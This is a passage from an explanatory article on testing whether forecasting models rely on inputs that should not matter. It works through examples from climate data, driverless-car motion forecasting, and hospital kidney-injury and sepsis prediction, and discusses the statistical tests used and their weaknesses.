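Tests of the group version give an idea of how often the non-causal direction produces a change. Ahmad and colleagues tested it on simulated brain scans with ten regions in two groups, where the first group influences the second but not the reverse. Their method found the correct direction in 56% of cases, the reverse in 17%, links both ways in 21% and no link in 6%. The best competing method, which cannot report links both ways, found the correct direction in 50% of cases and the reverse in 39%.

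Across all categories combined, replacing the causal group changed the affected group's errors in 77% of cases, and replacing the affected group changed the causal group's errors in 38%. In a robustness check, that 38% would count as reliance on a non-causal input, and some of it may be such reliance. The simulated scanner records a delayed blood response every three seconds, and the delay varies between regions, so activity in an affected region can show up before the activity that caused it.

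Chance may also have contributed. The method reports a link if even one series in the target group responds. With five series tested independently, at least one would respond by chance 23% of the time at the 5% level and 41% of the time at the 10% level, unless the analyst tightened the threshold. The network may also have been poorly trained. Ahmad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2024), who first published these figures in *Deep Learning-based Group Causal Inference in Multivariate Time-series*, noted that series of 200 time points were too short for the network to learn the relationships properly.

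The climate and vegetation data have no known causal links to check the results against. The 2025 study used measurements from four sites, with temperature and incoming sunlight as the climate group and photosynthesis and respiration as the ecosystem group. It divided the record into periods with stable statistics, roughly summer, winter and the transitions between them, and tested each period separately. The table gives the share of tests with each result. All the shares are close to multiples of one sixth, so each site probably had about six tests.

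| Site | Climate to ecosystem only | Ecosystem to climate only | Both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hainich, deciduous forest | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Monte Bondone, grassland | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Puechabon, evergreen forest | 34% | 0% | 66% |
| Tonzi Ranch, savanna | 34% | 0% | 66% |

Ahmad and colleagues interpret the links in both directions as strong feedback between forests and climate. Vegetation can affect the temperature of the air around it, but it hardly affects how much sunlight arrives. But because photosynthesis depends on sunlight, a network could use photosynthesis as an indicator of how bright the past few days have been. The results fit either explanation, and the shares don't show whether the temperature or the sunlight forecasts changed. In the 2024 version, which didn't divide up the record, Ahmad and colleagues found links in both directions only at Hainich and a one-way link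 from climate to ecosystem at the other three sites.

The El Niño results are easier to interpret. Surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific influence the weather in British Columbia. The method found this link in 66% of tests and no link in the rest, and it never found a link in the reverse direction.

Ahmad and colleagues also studied an observatory in Moxa, Germany, where lasers measure tiny movements of the Earth's crust. Weather and groundwater affect these measurements, but strain in the rock doesn't affect the weather, so strain is an ideal non-causal input for a weather forecaster. However, they report only F-scores, which combine missed links with false ones and so don't show how often replacing the strain series changed the weather forecasts.

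### How many windows the test needs

When the knockoff replaces the wrapper weight in the kiosk model, the residual variance rises fourfold, from 0.5 to 2.0. This doubles the width of the residual distribution, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is not very sensitive to differences in width. For two normal distributions with the same centre and a fourfold difference in variance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is only about 0.16.

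With 30 independent residuals on each side, the gap must reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so lowering it to 0.16 takes about 140 residuals a side. With only 30, the owner would usually find no significant change and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the wrappers. If the residuals are normal, an F-test with 30 a side would detect a fourfold difference in variance in more than 90% of samples.

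Ignoring the sign of the errors also helps. The largest gap between the distributions of absolute errors is 0.32, twice as large as before, so about 35 errors in each sample are enough to lower the test's threshold to that level. The 2024 and 2025 papers similarly use the average absolute percentage error in each window. Averaging should make the test more sensitive still, because it narrows both distributions. But absolute errors stay the same if a model switches from forecasting too low to forecasting too high by the same amount, so the test would miss that change. Percentage errors also become enormous when the recorded value is close to zero, which can often happen in a series with its seasonal cycle removed, such as the El Niño temperatures.

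Counting overlapping forecast windows can overstate the sample size. In 2022, Ahmad and colleagues gave a range of 20 to 30 for their windows and a step of 5 to 10, but did not make clear whether the range was the number of windows or their length. Twenty to 30 windows would be a small sample. If the range was the length, neighbouring windows shared between half and five-sixths of their time steps. Thirty windows of 30 steps, each starting 5 steps after the last, cover only 175 steps, fewer than six separate windows would. A test that treats them as 30 independent observations will tend to find differences too easily.

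Pairing has the opposite effect. Both sets of errors come from the same windows, so a flood that is hard to forecast increases the error in both. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test allows for one sample containing more floods than the other by chance, which cannot happen here, so its threshold for a significant gap is higher than necessary. If the model ignores the input entirely, the two sets of errors are identical, apart from any randomness in how the network generates its forecasts, and the test has almost no chance of a false alarm. With both overlap and pairing, the nominal 5% is a poor guide to the real rate of false alarms.

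In 2025, Ahmad and colleagues compared several tests on synthetic samples whose mean, variance or size they altered. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and two similar ones detected the changes more than half the time. The others, including the paired Wilcoxon test, did worse. If the two samples were generated separately, pairing has no benefit, so the comparison is unfair to the Wilcoxon test. The Wilcoxon also tests for a shift rather than a change in spread, so it needs to be run on absolute or squared errors.

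An analyst could allow for both pairing and overlap by grouping consecutive windows into blocks, then tossing a coin for each block to decide whether to swap its errors from before and after the replacement. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference in average absolute error would arise by chance. The analyst needs enough blocks, and each must be much longer than a window.

The original 2021 method paired each error after replacement with the error before it and took the logarithm of their ratio. It detected the network's use of the Isar, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version a year later did not. A less sensitive test would explain the change, though the papers may also differ in other settings. The later result looks better as causal discovery because a false link has disappeared, but it may be worse as a check on the forecaster because the test may have missed the network's use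 of the river.

### Keeping the order in time

River flows change gradually, so today's flow is a good guide to tomorrow's. The knockoff formula does not account for this, because it draws each time step separately using only the covariances between series at the same moment. Suppose two gauges each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and all correlations fade by a factor of 0.9 per day. The largest equal diagonal entries of S are then 0.4, and each knockoff has a correlation of 0.58 with its own value on the previous day, compared with 0.9 for the real series. If the gauges were uncorrelated with each other, these entries could be 1, and each knockoff would be noise with no correlation from one day to the next.

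A network trained on smooth series would then receive a jagged one, and its errors might change because the input is unrealistic. *DeepLINK-T* (2024), which combines knockoffs with the same type of recurrent network as DeepAR, points out that standard knockoff theory is for data without correlation over time. *High-Dimensional Knockoffs Inference for Time Series Data* (2021) handles this dependence by splitting the data into subsamples and combining the evidence from each. It also describes the usual assumption of a known input distribution as too strict for time series.

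An analyst could preserve the order by building one knockoff for the whole stretch, with each day's value as a separate input. Exchangeability would then also cover the correlations between days. But the neighboring days nearly determine each value, so the entries of S have to be small. For a single long series with variance 1 and the same daily factor of 0.9, equal entries cannot be much larger than 0.1, compared with 1 for the day-by-day version. If a linear model uses one past day of that series, its residual variance then rises only about a tenth as much, and detecting the rise takes far more data.

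## Driving: deleting road users who should not matter

A map shows that water from the Isar cannot reach the Danube gauge at Dillingen, but most forecasting problems have no such map. In traffic, people can supply the missing knowledge, because anyone who drives can watch a street scene and point out the road users that matter to the driver. In *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and the driverless-car company Waymo used such judgements for the first large test of this kind on motion forecasting. Motion forecasting means predicting where a vehicle will go over the next few seconds.

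The forecasting models receive a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights, and about a second of recent movement for the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around an autonomous vehicle. They use these to predict the vehicle's path up to eight seconds ahead. The vehicle's recorded path is the target, and the other road users, called agents in this field, are the inputs under test. Roelofs and colleagues deleted the agents that should not matter, kept the recorded path unchanged, and measured how the errors changed.

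### Five labellers for every scene

The scenes were 20-second clips from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Five people watched each clip and marked as causal any agent whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. They were told to mark an agent when in doubt, and an agent counted as causal if at least one of the five marked it.

The rule is cautious because wrongly deleting an agent does more harm than wrongly keeping one. If someone marks a non-causal agent as causal, it merely stays in the scene. But if all five overlook a cyclist who made the vehicle brake, the test deletes the cyclist and keeps the recorded path, which still includes the braking, so a good model will appear to fail.

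On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were causal, and these were 28 m from the vehicle, compared with 49 m for all agents. All five labellers agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24% had only one vote, so a majority rule would have deleted many more agents. The labels don't quite match the recorded paths. Waymo's *Motion* page describes the dataset as an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous driving, so software chose some of the paths, and it may have reacted to agents that a human driver would ignore.

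Roelofs and colleagues made four altered copies of the data, each with a different group of agents missing:

- all non-causal agents
- a random selection of non-causal agents, as many as the scene has causal ones
- all agents that moved less than 0.1 m, such as parked cars, whether or not they were causal
- all causal agents, as a control

Roelofs and colleagues tested three leading neural networks, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. Each outputs several possible paths, because a car approaching a junction might turn or go straight on. The error measure, minADE, is the size of the residual for the best of six predicted paths, meaning the smallest average distance between any of them and the recorded path. They averaged it over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds.

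### Why the average hides the effect

Deleting every non-causal agent raised the average error of MultiPath++ by only 5%, from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, because the error fell in 43% of the scenes and this cancelled most of the increase in the others. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute change in error across scenes, which was 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error.

The two averages together show how much the increases and decreases cancelled. Averaged over all scenes, the increases minus the decreases come to 0.019 m and their sum is 0.141 m, so the increases contribute 0.080 m and the decreases 0.061 m. Dividing each figure by its share of the scenes, 57% and 43%, gives an average change of about 0.14 m in both groups, so where the forecast improved, it improved on average by about as much as it worsened elsewhere.

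Roelofs and colleagues found the improvements surprising, but a lower error doesn't mean that the model represented those scenes more accurately without the extra agents. If deletions shifted every predicted path slightly in a random direction, the error would fall in almost half the scenes. The recorded path is also only one of several that a sensible driver could have taken. An improvement counts against the model as much as a deterioration does, because both show that the model responded to the deletion.

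A comparison of residual distributions could also miss the effect, because increases in some scenes can offset decreases in others. The absolute change per scene is a stricter measure than residual invariance but looser than prediction invariance, since a predicted path can move without changing its distance from the recorded path. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure for learned traffic simulators in *Beyond Simulation*. When they forced one vehicle to repeat its recorded path, the simulated traffic became more realistic in some scenes and less realistic in others.

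Even the absolute average doesn't show how uneven the changes were. In most scenes the error changed by 0.1 m or less. The scenes that matter most for safety are the small number where it changed by more than 1 m, and sometimes by as much as 8 m.

### What deleting the causal agents revealed

The absolute measure counts every small change in error, so a figure such as 37.5% means little without a comparison. The control provides one by deleting real causes, such as a car ahead that made the vehicle brake. As with temperature at the kiosk, a good model's error should grow when it loses a real cause. The table gives the average absolute change as a percentage of each model's original error.

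| Agents deleted | MultiPath++ | SceneTransformer | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-causal | 37.5% | 26.8% | 25.7% |
| Non-causal, as many as causal | 16.4% | 9.3% | 10.6% |
| Stationary | 25.0% | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| All causal (control) | 40.6% | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Deleting the non-causal agents changed SceneTransformer's errors almost as much as deleting the causal ones. But a typical scene has nearly seven non-causal agents for every causal one, so deleting the non-causal agents removes far more of the input. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each, deleting causal agents changed the errors 2.5 to 3 times as much, which suggests that the model can distinguish the two.

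Even deleting equal numbers of causal and non-causal agents isn't a fair comparison, because causal agents are closer to the vehicle and the models generally responded more to nearby deletions. A model that simply gave more weight to close agents would also respond more to the causal ones. Comparing causal and non-causal agents at the same distance would better test whether the models distinguish between them.

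Despite its faults, the ordinary average separates causal from non-causal agents better here. Removing the causal agents raised the mean error of MultiPath++ by 0.049 m, while removing the non-causal agents raised it by 0.019 m. Removing a causal agent tends to push the prediction away from the recorded path, so fewer of the changes in error cancel in the average.

### Why the models respond, and what reduced it

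Roelofs and colleagues examined the scenes with the largest changes and suggested several explanations. Some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road after the other agents were deleted. The model had probably used parked and waiting cars to work out where the road was, although it also had a map. In other scenes, all six predictions missed the manoeuvre that the vehicle actually made. Overtraining made the problem worse. The researchers trained one copy of MultiPath++ for a million steps, although it had begun to overfit at 210,000. In one scene, this copy predicted that the vehicle would slow down for no reason after agents were deleted.

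Unfamiliar input is another possible cause. Deleting every non-causal agent leaves about one agent in eight, and such nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data. The models did become more sensitive as the share of deleted agents rose. Unlike the knockoffs in the river study, deletion has no safeguard against unfamiliar input. The 37.5% may therefore combine reliance on particular agents with a general sensitivity to nearly empty scenes. A driverless car needs to handle those scenes too, but the two problems would need different remedies.

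For a version of MultiPath++ trained to predict every agent's path, increasing the training data from a tenth of the data to all of it reduced the change from 37.0% to 25.1% of the original error. The original error also fell, from 1.222 m to 0.900 m.

Training on scenes with agents missing had mixed results. Randomly dropping 10% of the agents whose paths the model did not have to predict lowered the sensitivity to 22.0% but raised the error on intact scenes to 0.948 m. Dropping only stationary ones gave almost the same sensitivity, 22.3%, and lowered the error to 0.819 m. Roelofs and colleagues then used the human labels for about 30,000 scenes to drop only non-causal agents during training. This reduced the absolute change from 0.150 m to 0.138 m, mostly because the model was more accurate. As a share of the original error, the change fell only from 38.0% to 37.0%.

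### When the recorded path is no longer the right answer

The test assumes that the vehicle would have taken the same path without the deleted agents. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan et al., 2023) argues that this is often false, for two reasons.

The labels leave out indirect influence. In one example from the labelling policy, the vehicle is behind a queue of five cars. If the car at the front brakes, the others will eventually brake too, but the labellers only had to mark the car directly ahead of the vehicle. The car at the front would then be labelled non-causal, and the test would delete it.

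In the kiosk example, the morning forecast was also an indirect cause, but replacing it was harmless because it acted through the gate count, which the model had. The equivalent of the gate count here is what the car directly in front does over the next eight seconds. The model doesn't have that information, but the first car's movements help to predict it. A good model should therefore use the first car, and its prediction should change when that car disappears. If the car had really been absent, the vehicle might never have braked.

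Agents that do not matter individually can still matter together. If two pedestrians block the road, removing either changes nothing, but removing both lets the vehicle go. Roelofs and colleagues used this example to criticise an earlier method that removed agents one at a time. Their cautious labelling rule would probably catch such an obvious pair, but people may overlook subtler combinations. In simulations by Rahimi and colleagues, a pedestrian often took a different path after the removal of more than two neighbours who did not matter individually.

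Both problems are worst when the test deletes all the non-causal agents at once, which is also when the models looked least robust. Some of that sensitivity may be correct behaviour, but recorded data can't show how much, because nobody can rerun the real scene without those agents.

Roelofs and colleagues also compared the predictions with each other. They drew the predicted paths on a grid of half-metre squares and measured how much the sets from before and after a deletion overlapped. This avoids using the recorded path but doesn't solve the problem, because a good model's predictions should also change if the deletion would have changed the vehicle's behaviour.

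### Rerunning the scene in a simulator

Rahimi and colleagues simulated the missing outcomes with ORCA, a program in which pedestrians walk towards their goals while avoiding each other. After running a scene, they removed one pedestrian and ran it again. The average distance between the main pedestrian's two paths is the true effect of the removed pedestrian. They called that pedestrian non-causal if the effect was below 0.02 and causal if it was above 0.1. A causal pedestrian was indirect if the main pedestrian never had them in view.

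Rahimi and colleagues then compared each true effect with the change in a model's predicted path when the same neighbour was removed from its input. Across six models, the average discrepancy was 0.02 to 0.05 for non-causal neighbours and 0.33 to 0.72 for causal ones. They concluded that the models were already partly robust to non-causal agents. The models' greater weakness was underestimating real influence, especially indirect influence.

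This weakens Roelofs and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't overturn it. A model that ignored every neighbour would have almost no discrepancy for the non-causal ones, so a small discrepancy can mean that the model responds little to any neighbour. The underestimated causal effects suggest that this is part of the explanation. The simulation also removed one neighbour at a time, and the Waymo models were much less sensitive to small deletions too. Only about 10% of the simulated pedestrians were non-causal, compared with 87% of the agents in an average Waymo scene, so there were few irrelevant neighbours to affect the models' predictions.

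Rahimi and colleagues also used the simulated effects for training. They took pairs of neighbours with different true effects and removed each in turn. They added a penalty unless removing the more influential neighbour changed the model's internal representation of the scene more than removing the other did. They applied this ranking method to AutoBots, the strongest of the six models, and tested it on two kinds of out-of-distribution scene, one with about 30 people instead of 13 and one set in a narrow street. It generally gave lower prediction errors than the original model, a version that used only yes-or-no labels, and a version trained by dropping non-causal neighbours, as Roelofs and colleagues had done.

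Training on simulated effects also helped with real pedestrians, although the real recordings had no causal labels. The researchers trained AutoBots on recorded paths and simulated effects at the same time. With a quarter of the real data, this model's average error was 0.516 m, about the same as the 0.517 m that AutoBots reached with all the real data but no simulated effects. With all the real data and the simulated effects, the error was 0.494 m.

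Teaching the model only to disregard non-causal neighbours did not bring this benefit. Adding ordinary simulated scenes to all the real training data gave an error of 0.507 m, and also removing the non-causal pedestrians from those scenes gave 0.508 m. The gain came from learning how much each neighbour matters, which the deletion test for non-causal agents does not measure.

### Building the selection into the model

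Another approach is to train the model to select which agents to use. In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) built a forecaster called CRiTIC around a mechanism they call causal attention gating. A separate network first estimates, from the agents' recent movements, which agents influence which others. The forecaster is a transformer, a neural network that combines information from different inputs using attention weights. CRiTIC multiplies these weights by the estimated links, so little or no information passes between agents without a link. A penalty keeps the number of links small, so the model has to limit them to the agents that improve its forecasts most. Training uses no human labels.

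Ahmadi and colleagues deleted the non-causal agents from the Waymo scenes and used the same measure as in 2022. They compared CRiTIC with MTR, the transformer it is based on.

| Model | Original error | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 m | 0.073 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of possible links | 0.362 m | 0.058 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of possible links | 0.389 m | 0.039 m | 9.9% |

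The model with the fewest links is the most robust and the least accurate of the three. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a model with no links would score 100% for robustness but would be unsuitable for traffic. It would be equivalent to the constant predictor in the kiosk example. They recommend reporting robustness alongside how much attention a model gives to other agents.

They also trained and tested the models in different places, using INTERACTION, a dataset of traffic at 11 locations around the world. Moving to new locations raised MTR's average error from 0.14 m to 0.42 m, and CRiTIC's from 0.19 m to 0.39 m. CRiTIC's increase was 29% smaller, but most of that difference comes from its larger error in familiar locations. In the new locations, its average error was only 0.03 m lower than MTR's, and its error at the end of the path was the same.

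### Newer models and unstable training

The most recent figures based on the human labels look much better. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) tested MTR and another transformer, EDA. Deleting the non-causal agents changed the errors by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, while deleting the causal agents changed them by 61.7% and 72.7%.

These results do not establish that sensitivity to irrelevant agents has fallen by half or more since 2022, because the studies used different set-ups. Jost and colleagues used different architectures, trained them on only 20% of the Waymo data and averaged over five training runs. Such differences can matter a lot. When Ahmadi and colleagues also trained a version of MTR on 20% of the data, they measured a sensitivity of 19.5%, not 12.7%. The percentages may also have different baselines. MTR's average error was 0.384 m in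 that test and 0.673 m in the main benchmark of Jost and colleagues, so the same change in metres would be a much smaller percentage of the error in the benchmark.

Dividing the causal figure by the non-causal one removes the baseline. That ratio was 1.0 to 1.2 for all the models in the 2022 study, and it is 4.9 for MTR and 4.3 for EDA. The newer models may therefore be better at identifying the agents that matter, but confirming this would require testing old and new models under identical conditions.

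Jost and colleagues also estimated how much each agent helps or harms a forecast. They added the agent to many random selections of the other agents and averaged the change in accuracy, which is called a Shapley value. The table shows the average error with different agents present. They tested the forecaster QEANet on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore.

| Agents given to the model | QEANet on nuScenes | MTR on Waymo |
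|---|---|---|
| None | 1.116 m | 0.893 m |
| All | 1.053 m | 0.700 m |
| Only those that help | 0.961 m | 0.695 m |

For QEANet, removing the harmful agents improved the forecast more than adding all the agents had. But the researchers used the recorded path to identify which agents were helpful. An agent that shifts the prediction at random will sometimes improve it by luck, and selecting those cases afterwards will lower the error. For MTR, even this favourable selection made almost no difference.

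The instability between training runs is harder to dismiss. Jost and colleagues trained five copies of QEANet that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies agreed on which agents were helpful only slightly more often than chance. A single copy gave consistent results when run five times, so the disagreement arose in training. The comparison counts only whether an agent helped, not how much, so agents with tiny effects add to the disagreement. Even so, the results of a deletion test on one copy are a poor guide to the results on another. Equally accurate hospital models have the same problem.

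Jost and colleagues propose compressing the information about surrounding agents before the forecaster uses it. This lowered MTR's sensitivity to non-causal agents from 12.7% to 11.6%, but also its sensitivity to causal agents from 61.7% to 58.1%. EDA showed the same pattern. Both models became less responsive to other agents in general, and Jost and colleagues acknowledge that the method did not help the models distinguish causal agents from the rest.

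### Camera images and crowded scenes

Some driving models now work directly from camera images, so testers can't delete a road user by removing a row of data. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to replace single objects in 210 nuScenes scenes with a plausible background, then gave the altered images to NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1. Removing an object brought the best predicted path closer to the recorded one in 49.3% of cases.

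That figure resembles the 43% from 2022, but it is weaker evidence of a fault. Panda and colleagues had no causal labels, so the objects they removed included cars ahead and red lights. Alpamayo 1 also generates its paths partly at random, so a second run on the original image with new random draws would also come closer about half the time. Only 40% of the objects ranked in a scene's top three by influence stayed there across three runs with different seeds. An analyst could estimate how much of the effect comes from the missing object by rerunning the unaltered images and painting over patches of empty road.

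In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) also used the Waymo labels, but they combined deletion with a shift to a different kind of scene. They held out the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal agents, trained models on the rest, and tested them on the held-out scenes with those agents deleted. The average error of four leading models was 23% to 35% higher than on ordinary scenes.

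The deletions did not cause all of this increase in error. The baseline model receives only the vehicle's own past movements, so deleting other agents cannot affect it, yet its error was also 6% higher. Its error at the end of the path rose by 12%, while that of the other models rose by 21% to 27%. Busy scenes are evidently harder to forecast even without information about the other agents. Testing the same held-out scenes with every agent present would separate that difficulty from the effect of the deletions.

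## Kidney injury: equally accurate models that react differently

Copies of a driving model trained from different random seeds differed in which road users helped their forecasts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports similar differences between models in image recognition, language processing, genetics and medicine. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that are equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data. These models may rely on different inputs, and can then behave very differently when conditions change.

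The kiosk's wrappers are a different problem, because the most accurate linear model gives them a weight of 0.5, so anyone who fits one to enough records will rely on them. Suppose instead that the chemist also has a thermometer, which agreed exactly with the kiosk's on every day of both summers. A model that predicts sales from temperature alone can give the chemist's reading a weight of w and the kiosk's reading the remaining 1 − w, and its residual variance will be 1.0 whatever w is. If training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step, the starting point determines w. Replacing the chemist's readings with draws from other days makes the residual variance 1 + 2w². That is 1.0 for a model that gives no weight to the chemist's thermometer, 1.5 for one that averages the two, and 3.0 for one that uses only the chemist's.

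D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. Two pairs of values can therefore fit the counts equally well but forecast peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

### What the hospital records contain

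Their medical example is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common in hospital patients. They took a recurrent network that Tomašev and colleagues published in 2019 and retrained it using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The network reads each record in six-hour blocks and estimates the risk of kidney injury over the next 48 hours.

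Doctors diagnose the injury from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The creatinine level is a physiological signal because it reflects the state of the patient's body. The hour of the blood test and the choice of tests ordered with it are mainly operational signals, which depend on ward rounds, staffing and local habits. The table shows how the hour can become predictive.

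| | Midnight to 6am | 6am to noon | Noon to 6pm | 6pm to midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, all time points | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Creatinine samples | 332,743 | 320,068 | 89,379 | 67,765 |
| Kidney injury, time points with a sample | 6.2% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

Kidney injury is about equally common at all hours. But most patients have a routine sample in the morning, as part of a large panel of tests, and staff take extra samples later in the day from patients who need closer monitoring. An evening sample is therefore a sign of higher risk. A model can wrongly treat the hour itself as affecting risk, and people can make the same kind of mistake. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to biology. It came at least partly from more frequent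 testing of the sicker patients.

### Shifting the clock and removing tests

D'Amour and colleagues made two altered versions of the test data. In the first, they shifted each patient's whole series in time by a fixed offset, so that a night's measurements might appear to come from the afternoon. In the second, they also removed every blood test not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury, leaving a basic panel of creatinine, sodium, potassium, urea nitrogen, carbon dioxide, chloride and glucose.

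They expected a model that relied on physiology to make the same predictions as before, which is prediction invariance. The outcome is 1 or 0, and the residual is the outcome minus the predicted risk, so a change in the prediction changes the residual by the same amount. However, they compared accuracy, predicted risks and decisions rather than residual distributions.

They trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit (SRU, UGRNN and LSTM). Their accuracy measure combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, across all alarm thresholds, and adjusts for how common the injury is. On the ordinary test data, the models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100. The next table gives the average score of each type between midnight and 6am.

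| Type of unit | Ordinary data | Clock shifted | Clock shifted, tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRU | 34.7 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| UGRNN | 34.7 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| LSTM | 35.5 | 35.0 | 34.0 |

The SRU and UGRNN models were equally accurate on ordinary data, but the SRU models lost more accuracy when the data changed. The gap between the best and worst of the 15 models also widened. Within each quarter of the day, it was 1.1 to 1.2 points on ordinary data, 1.4 to 1.6 after the shift, and 1.6 to 2.0 after both changes. The gap on the whole ordinary test set is wider than in any quarter of the day, and the paper doesn't explain why. These differences are modest. LSTM models that differed only in their seed stayed within about half a point of each other throughout.

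The differences are easier to see in individual patients. D'Amour and colleagues took two LSTM models with different seeds and looked at time points with a creatinine sample. They moved each time point to every quarter of the day, removed the extra tests, and counted how often each model changed its decision about whether the patient was at risk. One model's decisions flipped 19,920 times and the other's 20,934 times, with only 6,882 flips in common. Almost four in five flips were from at risk to not at risk.

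The paper doesn't report how many decisions these totals come from. If they cover all the creatinine samples in the test set, with four versions of each, about 0.6% of decisions flipped. The small overlap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two models that relied equally on ordering patterns would still flip different decisions if they had initially placed different patients close to the threshold. The changes in predicted risk are better evidence, since one model was far more sensitive than the other.

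### Testing each trained model

Equally accurate kidney models differed in how much they relied on the time of day and the list of medical tests, so a result for one trained model can't be assumed to hold for another. A hospital that retrains its model each year needs to repeat the perturbation test each year, even if the code and the accuracy haven't changed. A developer who wants to make a claim about a method, and not just one model, needs to train several copies and report how much their results vary.

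Accuracy also doesn't reliably show which model is more robust. In their genetics example, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from interchangeable genetic markers, using mostly British data. Across these predictors, accuracy on other British people had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with accuracy on a non-British group.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that a patient's treatment can depend on which of several equally good models a hospital happens to install. It recommends combining several models and withholding the prediction in some cases. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to call one medical imaging model better than another.

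One advantage of underspecification is that if equally accurate models differ in how much they use an input, a developer can choose the one that uses it least without losing accuracy on ordinary data. The kiosk owner can't do this with the wrappers.

### Is a doctor's order a non-causal input?

D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their changes is purely operational, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carried information about the patient's body. The first model flipped 4,462 decisions when only the tests were removed and each sample stayed in its own quarter of the day. It flipped an average of 5,153 when the same samples were also moved to a different quarter. Most of the flips therefore probably came from the missing tests, and some of them may have been reasonable responses to losing physiological information.

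The time of a blood test doesn't injure the kidneys. But a doctor's order for the test reflects a suspicion, which may rest on things the record leaves out, such as how the patient looks. The patient's condition then affects both the order and the outcome, so it is a confounder, like sunny weather in the sunscreen and ice cream example. The order can also be an indirect cause of the outcome, because the test result may lead to treatment that prevents the injury.

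Orders also affect the recorded outcome, since a hospital that stopped testing creatinine in the evening would record some injuries later or not at all. The altered data keep the creatinine results, so the recorded diagnosis still fits them, but they don't show what would happen if the hospital changed its testing schedule.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this issue from data leakage, where a model receives information from the future. A model making a prediction this afternoon can legitimately use an order placed this morning. But the order doesn't exist before anyone suspects a problem, which is when a warning would help most, and it may mean something else at a hospital with different routines. The paper cites *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations. The models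 in that study used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no test results, vital signs or notes, yet they came close to published results for models with full records.

### Do ordering patterns carry over to other hospitals?

Pike (2026) tested this directly in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* by predicting deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One set of models used the course of each patient's measurements, and another also used their timing and frequency. The table shows how adding timing and frequency changed log loss, which measures error in predicted probabilities, so negative numbers are improvements.

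| Trained on | Tested on | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One institution | Later patients, same institution | −0.0056 |
| One institution | 204 hospitals | +0.0011 |
| Many hospitals | Other hospitals in the same database | −0.0040 |
| Many hospitals | The single institution, earlier patients | −0.0054 |
| Many hospitals | The single institution, later patients | −0.0038 |

The increase of 0.0011 is too small to distinguish from zero, but the patterns made predictions clearly worse when Pike gave every hospital equal weight. In 30 refits on resampled patients from the single institution, the patterns improved predictions at the 204 hospitals 11 times and worsened them 19 times. Using the course of the measurements instead of only the latest values improved predictions at those hospitals in all 30 refits.

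The models trained on many hospitals kept their advantage even when Pike cut their training data to the size of the single institution's dataset. This suggests that ordering patterns can carry over if the training data include enough different routines, although the databases also differ in their patients and definitions. It also means an analyst can't label these inputs spurious once and for all.

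Pike also deleted measurements without retraining the models, which is close to the test described here. For the models that used timing and frequency, deleting the final 12 hours of measurements raised the log loss by 0.032 more than deleting the same number at random. For the models that didn't, the difference was 0.007. As in the kidney study, deleting a measurement removes its value as well as the information about timing and frequency.

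### Sepsis warnings before the first order

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the records company Epic to predict it. Yang and colleagues tested whether an early version worked before doctors acted. When they included all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model had a 0.62 chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without. After they excluded predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning, this fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

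The updated version did much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its score ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. They suggest that the older version may have done badly partly because it used antibiotics as an input.

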